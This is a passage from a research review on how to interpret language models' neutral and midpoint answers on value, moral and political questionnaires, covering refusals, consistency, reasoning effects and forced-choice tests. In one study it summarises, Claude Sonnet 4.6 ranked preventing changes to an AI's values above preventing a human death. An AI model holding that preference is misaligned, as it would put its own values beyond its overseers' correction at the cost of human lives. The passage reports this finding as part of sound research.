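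The conversational models' lean is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in models from many companies and on most of the tests. Tam replies that such tests create the lean by not allowing balanced answers. A model asked to agree or disagree that the government should regulate companies more cannot say that there are arguments on both sides, and its forced answers may happen to be the ones scored as left-wing.

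Rozado's procedure gives this reply some support. When a model did not choose an answer, he asked again up to ten times. GPT-4 gave invalid responses 33% of the time, mostly statements that it had no political preferences. Its score leaves out these neutral answers and reflects what it chose when asked again.

But the reply does not cover all the tests. The 8 Values test allows the answer "neutral/unsure", and the models still scored significantly higher on all four of its left-leaning categories than on the four right-leaning ones. Tam used only open-ended prompts and never gave Llama a political test, so that study cannot settle the question. Even when a test forces a choice, that does not explain why models from different developers choose the same side.

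Post-training may well teach a model to discuss politics evenly while also giving it, or bringing out, leanings that appear when a test makes it choose. A lean on such a test therefore doesn't prove that training for neutrality has failed in conversation, but it does count against the claim that this training reliably carries over to questionnaires. Rozado could not tell whether the leanings came from post-training or were already present in the base models' training text.

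### Refusing, hedging and choosing the midpoint

Training can make one kind of neutral answer rarer and another more common. OpenAI's evaluation counts unjustified political refusals as bias, so training a model to do well on it should lead to fewer refusals and more balanced replies. On a questionnaire that accepts only a number, the closest option to a balanced reply is the midpoint. If a new version of a model refuses less and chooses the midpoint more, it may be just as neutral as the old one. A researcher who discards refusals would see only the rise in midpoints and might conclude that the model had become more moderate.

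Conversely, a model trained to refuse may never choose the midpoint, because it declines the items for which it would otherwise have chosen it. Refusal rates varied widely between the models that Wightman and colleagues tested, so comparing midpoints alone could miss much of the neutrality in some models.

Choosing the midpoint can also mean taking a position. Fisher and colleagues argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are themselves a position. On the question about the American military, "kept about as is" is a policy that some people support and others oppose. Tjuatja and colleagues added a different kind of middle option, "neither favor nor oppose", to a question about a national service programme, and choosing it takes no position. Learning not to take sides would explain why a model chooses the second kind of option, but not the first. If a model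 chooses both equally often, a preference for the middle of the scale is a more likely explanation than a rule against taking sides.

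## The view that neutrality is the model's considered answer

A neutral answer may also be the right one. Many value items leave out facts that a careful respondent would need, so "neither" or "it depends" can be more accurate than taking a side. On this view, researchers who treat a model's neutral answers as bias lose information about its values. Some evidence is consistent with this view. Large models often keep their answers when researchers reword a question, and many give firmer answers to easy moral questions than to hard ones. But their answers correspond only roughly to the relevant reasons, and most of the studies gave them no neutral option.

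### Items that leave out the circumstances

Respondents might rate the statement "It is more important for a child to learn obedience than independence" on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" (1) to "agree strongly" (5), without being told the child's age or situation. A parent might agree strongly if the child is three and lives beside a busy road, and disagree strongly if the child is seventeen and about to leave home. If the parent gives these cases equal weight, the average is 3, so the midpoint is the best single number, though "it depends" would be more informative.

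People can fill such gaps from their own lives, for instance by thinking of their children. A model that answers as itself has no such examples to use, so it has more reason than a person to respond "it depends".

If missing circumstances are the problem, models should answer more firmly when a question supplies them. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five wordings of each task. Models' scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average across the wordings, but their decisions in described scenarios varied by only 2.5%. This fits the prediction, although the two tasks may differ in stability for other reasons.

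*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The models then faced concrete dilemmas with the same two extra options. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly took sides, but the Mistral 3 8B models stayed neutral in nearly every dilemma. A lack of context cannot explain the Mistral models' neutrality, because the dilemmas described the circumstances.

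### Five states behind the same midpoint

Even a considered answer of 3 can mean several different things. The table shows five of these meanings for the statement about children. In it, the slight reason for obedience is that the child's grandparents, who visit twice a year, prefer obedient children, and the strong reason is the busy road.

| State | Why the answer is 3 | After the slight reason | After the strong reason | What sets it apart |
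|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate position | Children need a balance of both | 3 | 4 or 5 | The respondent prefers a balanced upbringing to either extreme |
| Indifference | Both are equally important | 4 | 4 or 5 | Any reason, however slight, decides the matter |
| Uncertainty | One may be more important, but the respondent doesn't know which | 3 | 4 or 5 | Evidence about how children turn out changes the answer |
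| Values that cannot be ranked | Neither is more important, but they are not equal either | 3 | 4 or 5 | More evidence about outcomes may not help |
| Non-disclosure | The respondent keeps a view private | 3 | 3 | Permission to give an opinion changes the answer |

The idea of values that cannot be ranked comes from philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and a third option could be better than one of them without being better than the other. Suppose that raising a child to be obedient seems neither better nor worse than raising a child to be independent. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the first would make it the better choice. If the choice is still open after that improvement, the two were not equal.

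Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that such options are still comparable. They are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. On both accounts, "equally important" would be the wrong answer on a questionnaire, and most scales don't include a correct answer.

Non-disclosure hides the respondent's view about children, but it can still be a considered policy. Fisher and colleagues list reasons for political neutrality that would support non-disclosure, including respect for people's autonomy and the difficulty of knowing which view is best.

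### What would count as evidence

Researchers can test for considered neutrality without deciding whether models have inner convictions. They can look for four patterns in the answers:

- The neutral answer is stable across paraphrases. If not, it depends on the wording.
- It is confined to some topics. A model that is neutral about everything probably has a habit.
- It responds to relevant facts and ignores irrelevant ones. A blanket rule would ignore both.
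- The reasons the model gives predict its other answers. If it says that obedience depends on age, it should answer differently for a toddler and a teenager.

### Stability when the wording changes

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, worked out how to tell an inconsistent model from an uncertain one. They gave 28 models moral scenarios with two possible actions, and asked about each scenario in six forms that varied the wording and the order of the actions. A model could split evenly between the actions in two ways, as these invented cases show:

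| Model | Choices | Average uncertainty within a form | Consistency across forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | Always action 1 in three forms, always action 2 in the other three | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | Each action half the time in every form | 1 | 1 |

Uncertainty here is entropy in bits, which is 0 for a certain choice and 1 for an even split. Consistency is 1 minus the average divergence of each form's answers from the overall average. Both models choose each action half the time, but only the uncertain one behaves like a respondent who finds the question hard.

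*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) extended such tests to 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Large models were about as consistent as people, both across paraphrases and across related questions on a topic. Base models were generally more consistent than post-trained ones, but this is weak evidence about their values, because a model that gives both options a probability of 50% on every question would count as perfectly consistent on this measure.

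Newer models also seem fairly stable when only the wording changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) rephrased clinical cases in which values conflict. Three frontier models changed fewer than 9% of their answers on average, compared with 3% when given the same text again.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports less stable answers. Over five identical runs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions in a task that asked them to predict which emoji goes with a tweet, though both were stable on mathematics. The emoji task is subjective, but it has little to do with values.

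### Hard questions and easy ones

Scherrer and colleagues gave models 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a dying parent commit suicide. Most models chose the sensible action in the clear cases and were split in the ambiguous ones, as we would expect if models are less certain about harder questions.

There are two reasons for caution. First, some of the apparent uncertainty may be refusal. The prompts told models not to reply that they could not answer moral questions, but if a model still gave no valid answer to one form of a scenario, the researchers recorded a 50% chance of each action. Second, seven of the models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, usually had a clear preference even in ambiguous cases, with splits averaging about 80 to 20.

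Moore and colleagues also found that models were less consistent on controversial topics. On their scale, which runs from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 0.46 (the maximum inconsistency for two options), Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. But a model that supports euthanasia in one answer and opposes it in the next is not neutral. It may be drawing a sensible distinction, for example between what is moral and what should be legal, or it may have no settled view.

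Organ allocation offers a more direct test, because people are often undecided about it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney. In some experiments, models could also choose a coin flip, but they still rarely expressed indecision, and did so much less often than people.

When the only options were the two patients, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of a model's. This difference is weaker evidence that models are overconfident, because the human answers came from many people and each model's came from one respondent answering repeatedly. The models' lack of coin flips is harder to explain if they are neutral because they recognize hard moral choices.

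### Relevant and irrelevant details

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' choices follow reasons. They wrote seven versions of a statement that differed in one relevant respect, ordered from worst to best. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 other statements. As the statement improves, a model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative.

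Across 100 such ladders and 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the sequences passed this test on average. The models mostly moved in the right direction, but with reversals. But when they compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

Without extended reasoning, models passed most often on life and species (68%) and least often on personal freedom (38%) and religion (40%). These differences are tentative because they come from only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text.

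Values that cannot be ranked could also produce this pattern. A respondent forced to choose between two such options must choose arbitrarily, even after one is slightly improved, so reversals would be common where values conflict. If a neutral answer were allowed and one option were improved step by step, that respondent should prefer the other option at first, stay neutral for several steps, and switch once near the end. An incoherent respondent would keep reversing. Ajayi and colleagues offered no neutral answer, so their results cannot distinguish unrankable values from incoherence.

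Details that should be irrelevant often change a model's answers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between countries or outcomes, either in response to a bare question or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the country choices in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

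Some of the shifts concerned serious matters. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions when asked a bare question. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the task changed a model's preferences or its guess about what the user wanted.

Models' reasoning was also most hedged when the question stood alone, as it does in a questionnaire. Models may be noticing that the circumstances are missing, but it could equally be that a bare question prompts a cautious, essay-like style, since naming the kind of text gives no information about which country or outcome is better.

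### Reasons that predict other answers

There is less evidence on whether models' reasons carry over to other answers, and most of it suggests that they don't. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites work that found a systematic gap between the moral principles models state and the judgements they make. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) inferred models' values from short and long answers and found that the two sets of values were only weakly correlated.

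Neither result is specific to neutral answers. A researcher could test neutral answers by asking a model why it chose "it depends", changing the circumstance given in the explanation, and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Mahajan and colleagues recorded how often models chose "depends" but did not run this test.

### The objection that there is no view to report

If trivial changes to a question alter the answer, the model may have no view. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

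The models first answered 180 opinion questions with four options each. Reversing the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, so the format often affected the models' answers more than nationality affected people's.

They then had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models to rate 600 pairs. When the models rated each letter separately, the ratings clustered around neutral, but when the models compared the two letters directly, their preferences varied more and were sometimes extreme. The number of options, the role given in the prompt and whether the prompt asked for reasons also changed the results for some values. A model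 that gave neutral ratings in one format therefore did not necessarily give them in another.

Two further tests looked at culture more broadly. In the first, a model's answers on one or two cultural dimensions predicted its overall profile poorly, but the same was true of countries. In the second, models were prompted to answer as people from particular countries. Their answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another, or 1.9 times with optimized prompts. These ratios probably exaggerate the difference, because a country's figure averages many people's answers and so leaves out individual extremes.

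Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality when it had to choose. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to save a person from one country or another, using 11 countries and presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale, but favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without that option.

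Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely products of the question format. But GPT-4o gave the same neutral answer across countries, and expressed preferences only when the midpoint was missing. Its neutrality could reflect a belief that lives are equally valuable, a rule against ranking nationalities, or a habit of choosing 3. Changing the number of lives would help distinguish the first explanation from the other two. A respondent who values all lives equally should prefer saving two people to saving one, wherever they live, while a strict rule or habit would still produce "no preference".

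The broader objection is strongest for models whose answers change with the order of the options. A 3 from such a model resembles the answers of the British respondents in Sturgis and colleagues' study who chose the midpoint, most of whom had no opinion. Researchers should treat it as missing data. This doesn't mean that every neutral answer is meaningless, and Khan and colleagues themselves say that their work does not show such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid.

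Models can also give repeatable answers when a prompt rules out neutrality. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), four models that had to take a clear stance on moral scenarios were generally consistent over six runs. This is a weak reply, because all six runs used the same prompt.

### The objection that the neutrality is a trained rule

A developer's rule against taking sides would also make a model consistently neutral on some topics. Staying neutral across paraphrases, and only on certain topics, therefore cannot show that the model's neutrality is considered. It is more informative to see whether the answer changes with the details of the question, because a rule about a topic should apply whatever the facts, but give way when the user has permission to override it.

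Some models give a neutral answer at first but choose a side when pressed. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models initially declined to endorse an action in moral dilemmas, and the researchers then pressed them for a clear choice. Such a choice could reveal a withheld view, but an undecided respondent would also have to pick something. The choices would point to a withheld view only if they were consistent across different versions of the dilemma.

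Training can change how often a model expresses indecision. Dickerson and colleagues increased it by training models on a small number of human decisions, though the models were still not undecided in the same cases as people. Training may also reduce indecision. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 and similar models choose firmly in ambiguous scenarios because they were trained on human preferences.

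### Whether a trained value can be the model's own

The main reply is that a trained disposition can still belong to the model. People get many of their values from parents, teachers and the society around them, and we usually still consider those values their own. Anthropic makes a similar point in its constitution for Claude, saying that everyone's character comes from somewhere, though the company has an obvious interest in the question.

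If origin does not settle the matter, a theory of responsibility may help. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for what they do when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Researchers can test whether a model's answers respond to reasons, and Ajayi and colleagues' results suggest that current models' answers do so only in part. It is harder to say what would make the process the model's own. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people make a process their own by coming to see themselves as responsible for what they do, but a model might say it sees itself that way because of its training.

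Critics can also question the comparison with upbringing. Parents have limited control over their children, who meet other people and may later reject what they learned, but a developer can choose the answer it wants and keep training until the model gives it. This looks more like a thought experiment in which someone implants new values in a person overnight, and many philosophers doubt that those values would be the person's own. Developers don't control everything either, though, since models also learn from vast amounts of text and generalize in ways nobody planned.

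When interpreting a questionnaire, what the model learned matters more than whether it counts as the model's own view. Someone whose parents taught them that obedience and independence are equally important does hold that view, so 3 is the right score. If their parents had instead taught them never to discuss child-rearing with strangers, they could hold any view, and the score should be recorded as missing.

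## Does more reasoning make models less neutral?

Some models become less neutral when they reason before answering, and others become more neutral. The expected effect depends on why a model gives neutral answers. If it picks the midpoint as an easy default, it should do so less often when it reasons more, when it is more capable, or when the items are easier. If training has taught it not to take sides, reasoning should leave its neutrality in place, or strengthen it when the model writes out that rule before answering. If it holds a considered moderate view, its answers should also stay neutral, because the reasons for that view still hold.

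More reasoning could reduce neutral answers even if satisficing didn't cause them. A preference for the number 3 that saves no effort, like the one Ansari found with random numbers, might fade once a model has written about an item's content. A model might also stop following a trained rule if it reasons that a survey invites opinions. A drop in neutral answers is therefore stronger evidence against a considered view than for satisficing.

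### What effort could mean for a model

A person who marks 3 without thinking saves time and energy, but most language models run the same series of calculations for every token, so writing "3" takes as much computation as writing "5". If the prompt allows only an option letter, the model can't work longer on a hard item than on an easy one. Satisficing in Krosnick's sense does not apply, because it depends on avoiding work.

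Some researchers still use the theory as an analogy. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) compares models with survey respondents because both can give adequate answers without engaging deeply with the question. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) suggest more cautiously that satisficing "might have an analog" in models with limited computation. The computation before the first token may be too limited for the model to interpret an item, weigh the considerations and choose a point on the scale, so it falls back on a default. The model would then resemble a respondent who lacks the ability to answer carefully more than one who lacks the motivation.

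Reasoning models write varying amounts of intermediate text before answering, and each extra token adds computation that can shape the answer. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models with light or moderate reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question, about two short sentences, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Two studies that both turn reasoning on may therefore be testing very different amounts of it.

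### The POBs survey

*Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) measured how reasoning affects neutrality. Its Preference, Opinion and Belief survey (POBs) has 401 questions on 20 topics. Fourteen topics set two positions against each other, such as socialism and capitalism. The other six, which include global conflicts, careers and sports, don't have two clear sides. Each question has five options on a scale and a sixth, "Refused".

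Ten models answered every question five times under each of three prompts:

- **Direct:** choose an option and give no explanation.
- **Reasoning:** write out the reasoning, then choose.
- **Self-reflection:** reread the earlier reasoning and answer, then confirm or change the answer.

Kour and colleagues give each answer a polarity, *p*, of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The midpoint scores 0, and so does a refusal. Their non-neutrality index for a topic is:

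index = average over all questions of (|*p*₁| + |*p*₂| + … + |*p*ₖ|) / *k*

Here *k* is the number of valid answers the model gave to a question. A model's overall index is its average over the 20 topics and ranges from 0 (complete neutrality) to 1 (only extreme answers). A model that always chose "agree" would score 0.5, as would one that picked among the six options at random.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Self-reflection |
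|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Large | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

With reasoning, the index rose for six models and fell for four, and the average barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.56. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 0.43 to 0.25, as all five scores that started below 0.5 rose and four of the five that started above it fell. None of the three explanations predicts this narrowing. Perhaps format habits pull some models towards the middle and others towards the ends, and reasoning weakens both kinds of habit.

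### Fewer refusals or fewer midpoints

Because the index counts refusals as neutral, it can rise when a model refuses less, even if its use of the midpoint stays the same. The paper's appendix shows that this matters for the GPT models, which refused most often under the direct prompt and much less often when they reasoned.

The appendix also lists the share of valid answers by topic, which averages about 74% for GPT-4o. It does not specify the prompt, but if these are direct answers, we can roughly estimate how much of GPT-4o's rise came from fewer refusals. An index of 0.45 with 74% of questions answered means the answers GPT-4o gave had an average strength of 0.45/0.74, or 0.61. If reasoning had ended the refusals and changed nothing else, the index would have risen to 0.61, most of the way to the observed 0.64. The estimate falls to 0.56 if the missing answers include the 7% that broke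 the required format, since the index leaves those out. Fewer refusals could therefore account for more than half of the rise.

Fewer refusals cannot explain the rise in the index for Qwen 2.5 72B, which answered about 97% of the questions. Ending its few refusals would have raised its index only from 0.36 to 0.37, but it reached 0.54. Qwen must have chosen the midpoint less often, moved from mild to strong answers, or both. Its rise is the strongest evidence of satisficing in the survey, though the index can't show which of these changes occurred.

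Llama 3.3 70B answered more than 99% of the questions, and Kour and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently increase refusals. Llama's fall from 0.79 to 0.69 therefore probably reflects more moderate answers. If Llama had an easy default, it was to give strong answers rather than neutral ones.

### Whether reasoned answers fit together better

Satisficing theory predicts that respondents who think more will choose fewer midpoints and give answers that are more consistent with each other. Kour and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers were when they repeated a question. This reliability score fell with reasoning in nine of the ten models, for example from 0.95 to 0.92 for Qwen 2.5 72B. They also measured the agreement between a model's answers to different questions on the same topic. With reasoning, this score fell from 0.54 to 0.49 for GPT-4o, hardly changed for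 Qwen, and rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B.

A model that always gives the neutral answer, 3, gets a perfect score on both measures, so we should expect a model to become somewhat less consistent when its answers move away from 3. This can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B became less reliable, since its answers became more moderate. Kour and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning can take different paths each time and so reach different answers.

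Self-reflection sometimes moved a model's answer to the opposite end of the scale. When asked "How concerned are you about AI systems accessing and using your personal data?", Llama 3.3 70B first chose "extremely concerned". On reflection, it wrote that an AI has no personal data and changed its answer to "not at all concerned". Being trained to describe itself as an AI would explain this change, but the new answer counts as optimism about AI rather than neutrality. Changes this large were rare in GPT-4o but occurred in about 8% of answers from Llama 3.2 3B.

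### Firm and neutral topics

Under the direct prompt, the models consistently took firm stances on LGBTQ+ rights, women's rights and the environment. They were consistently neutral on religion and on individualism versus collectivism. On free speech and competition, they gave strong answers in opposite directions, so every model's average on free speech was close to neutral, between −0.15 and 0.16.

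A trained rule against taking sides in politics would explain the refusals better than it explains this pattern of stances. GPT-4 Turbo gave valid answers to only 9% of the questions on abortion and 28% of those on religion, as we would expect. But the same rule should also have made models cautious about LGBTQ+ rights, and it doesn't obviously explain why they were neutral on individualism. The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. Llama 3.3 70B drafted the questions, and no human group answered them for comparison, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for judging how neutral any one of them is.

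### Tests on newer reasoning models

Madur tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on 100 moral scenarios, first with reasoning off or at a minimum and then with more reasoning. The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models more often changed the ethical theory they named as the basis for the verdict, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. This suggests that their quick verdicts were not careless guesses. But the models had to choose between two verdicts, with no midpoint, so the study can't show whether more reasoning would have moved them off one.

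The study does suggest that uncertain answers are easier to shift. When the models answered without much reasoning, they disagreed on 21 scenarios. At least 14 of the roughly 25 changed verdicts were on these scenarios, and the changes usually brought the models closer together. Some of this could be due to chance, because Madur selected the scenarios for their initial disagreement.

The August 2026 workplace audit compared minimal with high reasoning effort in six models that played employees from descriptions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė divided the average change in each questionnaire score by the standard deviation of the changes across employees. The result averaged 0.37 for GPT-5.4 and 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.7, well above the 0.09 expected from repeating the same prompt. It was between 0.08 and 0.17 for the other four models. GPT-5.4's scores did not all move in the same direction. High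 effort made three of the six models more like the employees and the other three less like them. This measure does not show whether answers moved towards the midpoint.

The same audit tested Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.20 with and without reasoning, which allows a more direct comparison. Both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast chose the midpoint 9 percentage points more often than the employees did. Grok 4.20 chose it 18 points more often with reasoning and 19 points more often without. Reasoning made almost no difference to midpoint use in either model, contrary to what satisficing predicts. However, the models were answering as employees rather than for themselves.

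Two other studies from 2026 hint at opposite answers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) added a separate thinking step to political role-play and found that it made models somewhat less neutral. Yet in that step most models argued both sides and settled on a compromise, which could well be a 3 on a rating scale. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) tested models trained to use reasoning to predict individual people's survey answers. On data from an American election survey, the models were worst at recognizing neutral answers, so they often assigned a side to people who had taken none. Neutral answers may simply be hard to predict, and according to the paper, its recoding of the survey could explain part of the pattern.

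### Ability, difficulty and motivation

The table compares the predictions of satisficing with the evidence on models.

| Prediction | Evidence on models |
|---|---|
| More reasoning reduces midpoints | Possibly true of Qwen 2.5 72B, but not of the Grok models |
| More able models choose the midpoint less | Mostly against |
| Harder items bring more midpoints | Weak |
| Stressing that the answer matters reduces midpoints | No clear support |
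| Models that favour the midpoint also take other shortcuts | Mostly against, for agreement |
| Midpoints increase towards the end of a long form | No clear test |

Greater ability does not seem to reduce neutrality consistently, since larger models did not always choose the midpoint less often than smaller ones. In the August audit, OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose it 28 points more often than the employees did, compared with 10 points for GPT-5.4. But the gap was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for the larger Claude Opus 4.8, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close, at 11 and 13. When Rupprecht and colleagues added a midpoint to survey questions, the largest models they tested were among those that moved most consistently towards the centre.

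Yuan and colleagues found no steady trend with model size either. They told four sizes of Qwen 2.5 which moral values to endorse or reject, then gave them the Political Compass Test, which has no neutral option. The 7B model gave the fewest strong answers and the 32B model the most, with the 14B and 72B models generally in between. Strong answers may partly reflect how fully a model adopts the values in its prompt.

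There is less evidence on difficulty. Choosing among more options is arguably harder, and *QSTN* (2025) reports that 67% of Rupprecht and colleagues' models significantly favoured the middle of five-point scales, compared with 89% on eleven-point scales. However, the benchmark was equal use of all options, which puts only 9% of answers in the middle of an eleven-point scale. The same share of middle answers therefore exceeds the benchmark by more than it would on a five-point scale. In the August audit, answers to longer items did not differ more from the employees' answers.

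Rupprecht and colleagues also tested an appeal to motivation by adding "This is very important to my research!" and a warning not to refuse. Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly the same distribution of answers with and without the appeal on 82% of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 74%. The two smallest Llama models did so on only about 10%. This pattern is consistent with the prediction that motivation matters most when ability is low, but much of the change could be noise, because the smaller models also varied more when they answered an identical prompt repeatedly. The figures also don't measure whether the answers moved away from the midpoint, and the warning about refusals makes it hard to isolate the effect of importance.

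A satisficing model should also take other shortcuts, such as agreeing with whatever it reads. In the August audit, Nova 2 Lite leaned furthest towards agreement and tied with MiniMax M3 for the most midpoint answers. But across the 37 models, the two tendencies had a weak negative correlation of about −0.2, calculated from the published figures. This may be partly because a model that chooses the midpoint more often has fewer remaining answers that could show agreement.

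Models don't tire as people do, but earlier text in a long questionnaire could still affect later answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the effect of length by splitting the 68 items into 12 separate prompts. This changed the scores of all five models they tested, with Llama 4 Maverick's changing the most. To test for a fatigue-like effect, researchers would need to put the same items early in some prompts and late in others and compare how often models choose the midpoint.

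## What happens when the middle answer is taken away

Researchers can test whether a neutral answer hides a leaning by removing the neutral option and asking again. A model that leans to one side should keep choosing that side when the order of the options, their labels or the wording of the question changes. If it has no leaning, its choice should depend on these details. In studies that forced a choice, some models that otherwise mostly abstained showed strong leanings, while others showed little more than a preference for one option letter.

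Forcing a model to choose a side doesn't show why it was neutral. A habit of choosing the midpoint or a trained rule against taking sides could hide a lean, and a forced choice would reveal it in either case. A forced choice also doesn't distinguish a model that considers two options equally good from one that has no view, because both should choose arbitrarily. Even a stable choice may mean only that one option sounds more desirable, so some questionnaires pair options that sound equally desirable.

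### Telling a lean from a label habit

Suppose a model has to choose between truthfulness and privacy. In 100 trials with truthfulness as option A, it picks A 90 times. The researcher then swaps the options, and in another 100 trials the model again picks A 90 times. It has chosen truthfulness in 90% of the first set and 10% of the second, which averages to 50%. The model's strong habit of picking A has produced an average that looks like indifference.

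The table compares this model with three others.

| Model | Picks A when A is truthfulness | Picks A when A is privacy | Average for truthfulness | Average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label habit | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lean towards truthfulness | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Lean and label habit | 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

A researcher can tell the first model from the second by the average for A, but not by the average for truthfulness. If A is always listed first, the researcher can't tell a preference for the letter from a preference for the position, so some trials also have to list B first.

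In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas, 40 times each, and swapped the option labels in half the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 trials, whichever option B labelled, so it chose each side exactly half the time. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and chose the same side in 93% of trials.

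A habit of choosing by position can also make a real lean look weaker. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines how often models prefer model-written text to human-written text. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, and 83% of the time on items where it made the same choice in both presentation orders.

### Neutral comparisons and forced decisions

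The 24 models that Mahajan and colleagues tested often stayed neutral when comparing abstract values. The researchers also used forced choice to study whether a model's abstract priorities match its decisions. They took 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI and had the models compare every pair. The models then faced 3,000 dilemmas. In one, the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each action in a dilemma supports certain values, so choosing it counts as a win for those values and a loss for the values the other action supports.

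This gave two rankings of the 16 values for each model. The abstract ranking used the share of comparisons each value won, and the dilemma ranking used Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their wins and losses. Mahajan and colleagues compared the two with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They also varied whether the models could answer "equal" or "depends", and left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

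| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Generally higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the models were allowed to answer neutrally, about half or more of each model's abstract comparisons dropped out, but the remaining ones matched the forced decisions better. We would expect this if the models were neutral mainly where their preferences were weak, because forced answers to those comparisons would have added noise to the ranking. If they had been neutral at random, discarding those comparisons should not have helped.

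But discarding neutral answers also changes what the ranking measures. Suppose each value appears in 150 comparisons. Truthfulness wins 30, loses none and draws a neutral answer in 120, while privacy wins 60, loses 15 and draws a neutral answer in 75. Without the neutral answers, truthfulness ranks higher, with a win rate of 100% against 80% for privacy. If the model had to choose and split the neutral comparisons evenly, privacy would rank higher, with 65% against 60% for truthfulness. The model's preferences are the same in both cases, so some of the rise in correlation could come from the scoring. The wording may have contributed too, since the forced comparisons followed an earlier protocol whose questions varied more.

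A more direct test would use only forced answers, comparing those on pairs where the model chooses neutral when allowed with those on pairs where it picks a side anyway. If its neutral answers reflect weak preferences, its forced answers should change with order and wording more often on the pairs where it chose neutral.

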